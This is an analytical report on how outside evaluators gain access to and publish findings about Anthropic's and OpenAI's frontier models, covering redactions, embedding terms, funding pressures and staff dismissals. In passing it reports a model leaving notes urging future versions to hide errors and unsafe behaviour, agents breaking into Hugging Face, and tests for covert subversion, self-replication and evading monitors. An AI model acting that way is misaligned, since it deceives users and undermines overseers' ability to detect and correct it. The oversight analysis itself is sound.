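| METR publication | Developer's power over the text | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Block conclusions that depend on non-public information | Checklist details, reasoning extracts and context on an interim report removed |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Redact and block | One minor issue reworded |
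| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold its own non-public facts; comment on the draft | Some supporting details removed |
| February risk report review, May 2026 | Redact and block | No redactions |
| August risk report review (misalignment), October 2026 | Redact and block | No redactions; minor wording changes |
| August risk report review (automated research), November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Redactions important to METR's conclusions, described in the review |

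The most serious redactions came in the last review, even though Anthropic had less power to redact it than the other reviews of its risk reports. This is probably because METR had seen more confidential information. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so it had few secrets to reveal. For the November review, it had extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A statement that reports no serious redactions may therefore mean that the developer was restrained, or that it had shown the evaluator little worth removing. Six publications by one evaluator are not enough to tell which is more common.

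In the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. METR published a partial disagreement with Anthropic, and its accompanying report on AI-driven acceleration warned that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI progress. METR concluded that it had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outside researchers who doubt this conclusion know which evidence they would need, but they cannot check it unless Anthropic releases it.

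## Publication terms for evaluators working inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they found. An embedded evaluator sees much more confidential material than one who only tests a model, so the rules on publication matter more. The companies and the evaluators spent about two months negotiating those rules.

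### The September pledges and the evaluators' letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team from an organisation such as METR. The team would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether AI systems do what their developers intend) during training and in finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require the same of them.

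According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Anthropic's CEO promised the evaluators desks, badges, company computers and direct contact with staff. They could publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic, which could remove sensitive information but not findings merely because they were unfavourable.

The word "merely" leaves room for disagreement. If evaluators found that a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes, the finding would be unfavourable, but Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to keep the method secret. That reason alone could justify a redaction under Amodei's rule. The strength of the promise therefore depended on who would decide what was sensitive and whether the evaluators could object in public.

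Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea the same day. He said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. A few days later, according to Reuters, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their own findings. It added that developers should be able to protect sensitive information, and that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing began, a condition that caused most of the complaints in November.

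In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. Without that protection, a developer could keep every promise about publication and then not invite a critical evaluator back.

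### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Barring simultaneous work would make leaks less likely, but it would also reduce the supply of qualified people in a field with only a few dozen organisations.

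Both companies disputed the account, though neither denied all of it. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while building a working relationship with them.

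OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But three months earlier, METR had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before posting its text on GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can have the right to approve a report but only redact it in practice, so OpenAI's description of its practice does not show what its draft contracts contained.

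One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. The sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the outcome, but Anthropic did announce more generous terms on 15 October. The day before, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

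On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network) are off limits. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. That exception could be important if, for example, a new design let a model reason in a form that people cannot read, because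 a safety method that depends on reading the model's reasoning would stop working. METR would need to know about the design to judge the risk, but Anthropic would decide whether the risk was serious enough to tell METR.

METR may publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. These terms are much better than the ones for METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR published that review the same month, but Anthropic could have vetoed it.

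In return, the METR team accepted binding confidentiality agreements and works apart from its colleagues. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the six team members with few people to consult if they find something alarming or ambiguous.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has set up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters says Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access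 and wider publication rights after the review.

Anthropic lists freedom to publish as one of four things an outside evaluator of frontier models needs, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. By that standard, a first-tier evaluator does not yet have everything it needs. An evaluator described as "embedded" may also lack full freedom to publish. Anthropic called Accenture its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two companies had worked out how Accenture would report its findings, and said in October that its partnerships other than METR's came with more limited publication rights.

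### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

OpenAI first tried embedding outsiders in a July and August pilot with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises. Reuters reported that the evaluators, who could not disclose OpenAI's redactions, said they expected more transparency in future.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of its models. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. Each organisation received a different question.

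Apollo's is the most ambitious. A team of six will spend four months on whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. OpenAI had already reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The blog thezvi, which quotes the announcements at length, gives the four claims that Apollo will examine:

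- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim is the hardest to support. One clear case would disprove it, but to confirm it Apollo would need to know that OpenAI's records of internal use are nearly complete and that its monitors would have noticed an attempt. Gaps in Apollo's access therefore weaken a favourable conclusion more than an unfavourable one.

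METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and the monitoring data for that run. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI also hope to agree on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

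Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training. A second assessment of about eight weeks should follow in early 2027 and cover how the test results influence decisions to release a model. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

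### The terms compared

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, which have said the most about how they will publish. The entries come from Transluce's post and from the announcements as reported by Reuters, Infobae, Clubic, thezvi and UA.News.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Code, data, training results and saved model versions relevant to four claims | Selected models, alignment tests, their results and safety documents |
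| Excluded information | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; other material for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property | Anything OpenAI has not selected for the assessment |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact; Transluce cannot publish findings about models used only internally |
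| May the evaluator criticise redactions? | Yes, including whether they were justified | It may explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | It may contest them within OpenAI |
| Delay before publication | No limit reported | No limit reported | No limit reported |
| Disputes | No formal route reported | No formal route reported | OpenAI contact, then executives, then a board committee |
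| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Selected researchers |
| Duration | Ongoing, no end date reported | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-on planned |

On paper, METR and Apollo have fairly similar rights to publish conclusions, and they differ more in what they can see. Their publication terms still differ, however. Anthropic can redact only material in categories the parties agreed beforehand, while Apollo's terms refer to "confidential information". If Apollo's contract defines that phrase as broadly as the supplier clauses that OpenAI published in 2025, it could cover nearly everything Apollo learns or produces. Apollo's main protection would then be the bar on removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

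The evaluators also have different rights to comment on redactions. METR may say that Anthropic had no good reason to remove a passage. Apollo may say that a removal weakened its report, but that does not necessarily let it accuse OpenAI of cutting too much. Apollo's terms would clearly allow "We cannot show readers why we reached this conclusion" but might not allow "OpenAI removed this without justification."

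The lack of a reported time limit could cause problems for both. A right to publish without a veto is less useful if the developer can spend three months deciding what to redact, particularly if it releases the model in the meantime. METR had asked for timely publication the day before Anthropic announced its terms.

Of the three, Transluce has the clearest procedure for disputes but the tightest limit on publication.

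### Attestation: how a remark becomes publishable

Under a separate rule in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information based on its researchers' conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR used a less formal version of this process in 2025, when it asked OpenAI to confirm a checklist of statements about GPT-5.

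There are sensible reasons for such a rule. An engineer may misremember a detail or know only part of the story, so a report that relies on one remark could mislead readers. Staff may also speak more freely if they know casual comments will not be published.

In an invented example, Apollo is testing the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An engineer whom OpenAI has approved for interviews tells Apollo that a monitor on the company's internal AI agents was offline for nine days. The agents ran 200,000 sessions in the period under review, 18,000 of them during those nine days. Apollo has found no attempt in the monitoring records, but if the engineer is right, the records cover only 182,000 sessions and would not show misbehavior during the outage.

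Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to the outage. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can report the nine days and limit its conclusion to the other sessions. The two could end up negotiating the wording, because OpenAI might prefer to attest to "reduced monitoring coverage". Apollo would then have to decide whether to accept the vaguer statement or report that it had not received the one it asked for.

Apollo can also look for the outage in the monitor's log. If the log has no entries for those nine days, Apollo does not need to rely on the engineer's word or obtain an attestation. It is a little unclear whether a search prompted by the engineer's remark counts as independent, but it should, since the finding would be based on the log. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to remove the number of sessions if it regards figures on internal use as confidential. Apollo could then publish the conclusion without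 the number and explain what it had left out.

The worst case for readers is that OpenAI declines to attest and the log lies outside Apollo's agreed access. Apollo could then write something like "OpenAI declined to confirm a fact relevant to this claim, so we cannot conclude that no attempts occurred," but it presumably could not mention the nine days or the monitor. Readers would know that the claim was unsupported, but not whether the problem was a short outage or something much worse. They also would not know why OpenAI declined. The engineer might have been wrong, or OpenAI might have wanted to hide the outage.

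The right to report a refusal still gives OpenAI a reason to attest to minor problems, since an unexplained refusal could look worse than the truth. The incentive is weaker for serious problems. If the monitor had been off for six months, OpenAI might well prefer an unexplained refusal to disclosing that.

In the example, OpenAI had approved the engineer beforehand. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unapproved engineer who wanted to mention the outage discreetly would therefore probably come to OpenAI's attention before saying anything useful. OpenAI also recently dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over information they shared in outside work, which is likely to make staff even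 more cautious.

### Criticism and the companies' replies

Critics mainly fault OpenAI for not doing what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She argued that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Evaluators who can only ask about the documents they have received may never learn which others to request.

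The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that OpenAI often approves each member of the research teams and the staff they may interview. It also noted that METR said in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have codebase access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a first step but raised what may be the most important objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first job on Amodei's list. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, but OpenAI left that out of its first assessment. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators bargaining over small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain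 why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those that matter most for judging its key safety claims. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

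The security concern behind these limits is reasonable. Unrestricted access to a company's messages would expose product plans, personal matters and research secrets unrelated to the safety claims under review, and a single leak could be damaging. This concern explains why OpenAI might withhold access to Slack, but it is a weak reason for a company to choose whom an evaluator may interview, when the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement and cannot publish remarks without an attestation.

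The argument about missing standards is also fairly weak. Anthropic had no settled standards either when it gave METR wider access a month earlier, and by November OpenAI could consult both METR's proposal and the evaluators' letter. OpenAI's best defence is that this is only a first phase. It has named follow-on projects with METR and Transluce, so outsiders can check in 2027 whether the access grew. The early signs are mixed, given that Apollo and OpenAI publicly disputed the scope of Apollo's assessment in December.

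Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, criticized Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to have to leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Krell notes that banks get bigger teams, rotating staff and processes examined over decades. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that legislation require embedded evaluators.

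### Publications by December 2026

No report seems to have been published under either company's new terms for embedded evaluators by December 2026. METR interviewed staff and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data for its 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

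"We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the causes of the speedup were kept secret because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Anthropic could give the second reason for withholding almost any detailed explanation of rapid progress. If the redaction categories in METR's embedded agreement allow this, METR may be free to publish its conclusions but unable to show much of the evidence.

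The first results from OpenAI's programme were not yet due. If Transluce began on the day of the announcement, its six weeks would end on 28 December. Apollo had given no start date, but its four months would run until at least mid-March 2027.

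## How dependence on access, money and goodwill restrains evaluators

Apollo, METR and Transluce will probably want OpenAI to invite them back after their first assessments. OpenAI has discussed further work with METR and Transluce but is free to decide against it. Even without a threat, an evaluator in that position may hold back a criticism that its contract allows, because the developer might prefer a friendlier evaluator next time. METR acknowledged this pressure in a disclosure that NPR quotes, writing that its work with non-public models and its partly free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

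### A model of repeated access

Suppose an evaluator works with one developer and has to decide whether to publish a dissent. Publishing brings a one-off benefit, B, which covers everything the evaluator values about speaking out, such as warning the public or gaining a reputation for candour. It also raises the chance of losing access to the developer by p. Access is worth V a year to the evaluator in fees, data and influence. A benefit next year is worth d times the same benefit now, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

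If the access ends, the evaluator loses dV next year, d²V the year after, and so on. These losses add up to dV/(1−d), so dissent pays only if

B > p × dV/(1−d).

Suppose V = 10 and d = 0.8, which are invented numbers. The lost years are worth 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, for a total of 40. If p = 0.2, the evaluator gains from dissent only when B is above 8. If p = 0.5, B must be above 20.

An evaluator with a threshold of 20 would publish a finding worth 100 and withhold one worth 15. It could sincerely promise to speak up about a catastrophe, and keep that promise, while withholding many less serious warnings.

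The evaluator can also soften its dissent. Suppose access is worth 40 to the evaluator. A blunt statement is worth 15 but has a 0.5 chance of ending access, an expected loss of 20, so publishing it leaves the evaluator 5 worse off. A mild remark about "limitations" is worth only 6 but has a 0.1 chance of ending access, an expected loss of 4, so publishing it leaves the evaluator 2 better off. The evaluator publishes the mild remark, and readers cannot tell that it considered a stronger one.

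The next table shows how the threshold changes when the evaluator depends less on one developer. The numbers are again invented.

| Situation | Value of the access at risk | Threshold at p = 0.2 | Threshold at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, no protection | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Four developers of equal value, one of which may end access | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| One developer, access guaranteed for the next three years | 20.5 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
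| One developer, with donations replacing fees worth 6 of the 10 a year | 16 | 3.2 | 8 |

Having several clients helps most here, but only if the developers decide independently. If there is a one-in-three chance that the other three developers would follow the first in dropping a critic, the threshold at p = 0.5 doubles from 5 to 10. That chance may not be small, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their staff often know one another.

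A three-year guarantee roughly halves the threshold. A permanent one, which would probably need a law, would bring p to zero, and then any benefit from dissent would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers hold all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this. Even under a legal mandate, a developer could make access worse without ending it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. A critic who got 10 days instead of 14 would find it hard to prove retaliation.

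Funding an evaluator through donations removes the fees from V, but the evaluator still values the access for its own sake. Raising the discount factor d from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the threshold at p = 0.5 from 20 to 45, so an organisation that expects to do this work for decades has more reason for caution than one that thinks the next two years are decisive.

The model leaves out the risk of staying silent. If the public later learned that an evaluator had kept quiet about a danger, the evaluator could lose its credibility, and with it much of its value to developers. That risk lowers the threshold for speaking out, perhaps by a lot when the danger is likely to become public.

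### Restraint without a veto

The four companies that took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve it, so any restraint in the text beyond the redactions came from METR. METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the project and smaller decisions. This dependence was one reason METR let companies leave without the public finding out. METR also set itself a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

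Leaving out a claim that you cannot defend is good practice. Avoiding comparisons is harder to excuse, since a reader might well want to know which company monitored its AI agents least. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to think that it hid a disagreement about the overall risk. But the companies still had influence after their approval rights ended. METR and Redwood Research have also said that fear of deterring developers affected how they drafted their joint work.

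### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post on external testing that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, and that payment never depends on the results. This policy rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an assessor can still worry about losing the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described that worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?" Company auditors have the same reason to worry, because their clients also pay them.

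METR declines payment from developers. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, more than five times its total contributions in 2024, which CNBC put at $13.6 million. The money may arrive over several years, but METR could clearly afford to lose a developer's fees if it took any.

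METR does still accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and bill model use, and calls them significant. It also has personal ties to AI companies. METR disclosed in one report that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI company staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of links to Anthropic's investors and employees, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Some ties of this kind may be unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

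Accenture has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. They have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture said then that it would train 30,000 of its nearly 800,000 workers on Claude, Anthropic's model, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon Valley has much to learn from the spreadsheet jockeys it despises*.

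Researchers said in the September open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture fails that test. In the model, V for Accenture includes sales of Claude to its own clients as well as evaluation fees, so a damaging report could cost it far more than an evaluation contract. But Accenture is large enough to survive the loss, and Anthropic needs it to reach corporate customers. Anthropic might therefore hesitate to punish it, which would lower p. Nobody outside the two companies can say which effect is larger. Anthropic justifies paying Accenture directly by saying that the work is urgent and that no settled funding system exists. In the long term, it wants pooled or government funding.

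A developer can also offer an evaluator more than fees. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour. Still, an evaluator whose owners hoped for such a sale would have a very large V.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

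Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who explain its systems and know where the problems are. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang had helped promote an open letter that called for slower AI development.

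The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to an outside researcher to disappear on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

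OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

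The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. In the post, which The Indian Express quotes in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He also said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately.

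Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI may have been vague to protect the privacy of people it had good reason to dismiss, or because its reasons were weak. Disappearing messages are a common precaution, as Korbak says, but they would also have stopped OpenAI from checking what the researchers had shared. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record in earlier disputes. That record is a reason for suspicion but little evidence of what the messages contained.

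Whoever is right about the firings, employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. An employee could lose a salary and perhaps a large holding of shares, so even a small risk of that could keep someone quiet. Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three researchers asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo sets a clear rule, but that rule probably makes discreet warnings harder.

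Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, but its scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, though it presumably knows how Korbak communicated with it. Its confidentiality rules could explain the refusal, as could its interest in the agreement it was then negotiating.

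### The case that confidentiality buys access

People who defend quiet cooperation can accept the model and still reject the suspicion behind it. The model treats V as a benefit to the evaluator, but much of V may be the good the evaluator can do for others. If a year inside a developer lets METR catch a dangerous fault, giving up that year to publish a minor complaint would be a mistake. The inequality can therefore hold whether an evaluator stays quiet out of timidity or good judgment.

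METR's history supports this view. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's early description of its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, with some non-public access and free computing but no formal commitments. By early 2026 four companies were letting it test their most capable internal models, and in October Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR's embedded team publishes. A public campaigner would be very unlikely to get either concession.

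Deeper access also improves tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator who can only use a released product may mistake the effects of its safeguards for a lack of ability, and may reach usage limits before collecting enough data. Such an evaluator also learns of a danger only once the public is exposed to it. Evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability if they have access to a version without safeguards or to the model's internal workings. The paper lists non-disclosure agreements among the measures that let a developer grant this access without losing its secrets.

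Private findings can change what a developer does. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws in its production safeguards that METR and Redwood found from the inside. Cooperation has not kept bad news from the public. The report on the Hugging Face attack was alarming enough to contribute to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and to a national argument about AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR more access afterwards. In this case, publishing criticism seems to have done METR little harm and may even have helped it, since a developer gains little from the approval of an evaluator that never criticises anyone.

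This is a strong argument, but the Hugging Face case is a weak guide to ordinary cases. The attack was already public, and both companies were under great pressure to accept outside scrutiny, so dropping METR would have been embarrassing. An evaluator has no such protection when only it and the developer know about a finding. The argument also applies every year, because next year's access will always look valuable. An evaluator that accepted it without limit would never publish a serious criticism. Its private influence would probably shrink too, because a developer has less reason to fix a fault that it knows the evaluator will not reveal.

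### Evidence that could decide the question

The most useful evidence would be a full list of evaluations, including those that never led to a report, with what the evaluator found and whether the developer renewed its access. In a hypothetical case where developers renewed access after 18 of 20 favourable evaluations and 5 of 10 critical ones, the added chance of losing access after a critical evaluation would be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the threshold in the first example would be 16. The list would need to include private drafts, since an evaluator may have removed its sharpest criticism before publication. Readers would also need to interpret the list carefully, because developers might tolerate dissent from METR that they would not accept from a smaller organisation.

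A developer could test the claim about influence by publishing what its evaluators recommended in private, what it changed, and whether it did so before release. The case for discretion would be much stronger if private advice often delayed a launch or led to new safeguards than if developers fixed small faults and ignored objections to their main conclusions. Researchers could also give the same model to evaluators with different funding and compare their reports. If a law guaranteed access and the same evaluators then published more criticism, that would suggest they had been holding back.

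OpenAI's decisions in 2027 will provide a little of this evidence. If OpenAI widens Apollo's access despite their public dispute in December 2026, criticism will have done Apollo less harm than the model suggests. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI had set narrow limits before Apollo complained.

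## What evaluators have published about model releases since 2023

No full list of evaluations exists, but the published cases show what evaluators said about particular models, how the developer responded, and how long readers waited to find out. Some findings appear in the evaluator's own report and others only in the developer's system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, although it agrees on excerpts with the evaluator or shows the evaluator its summary before release. Even so, some of the harshest statements about new models have appeared in system cards.

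### Limited disclosure in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its system card described tests by ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR that December. ARC Evals had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at this. It also disclosed that ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC Evals would have to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge what it could do.

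ARC Evals published its own account a few days later, covering GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It agreed that neither model could replicate on its own, though both could complete many of the steps involved. METR later warned against reading much into this agreement. It said it had not audited either model, had worked under an NDA, and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release. METR then seems to have had no early access to a frontier model for about a year, so the gap in its reports from that period is probably due to a lack of invitations.

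In the autumn of 2022, Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, joined OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, a group of external testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. By his account, the early version would help with almost any harmful request, many of the other testers put in little effort, and OpenAI told them little about its planned safeguards. He took his worries to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI then removed him from the programme for discussing the model with outsiders.

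Labenz told this story publicly in November 2023, eight months after the release and just after the board had briefly dismissed Sam Altman. He also said that OpenAI had done more safety work than he had been able to see. He is the main source for the details, and OpenAI had a legitimate interest in keeping an unannounced model secret. But the rule he apparently broke also stopped testers from asking independent experts whether their worries were justified.

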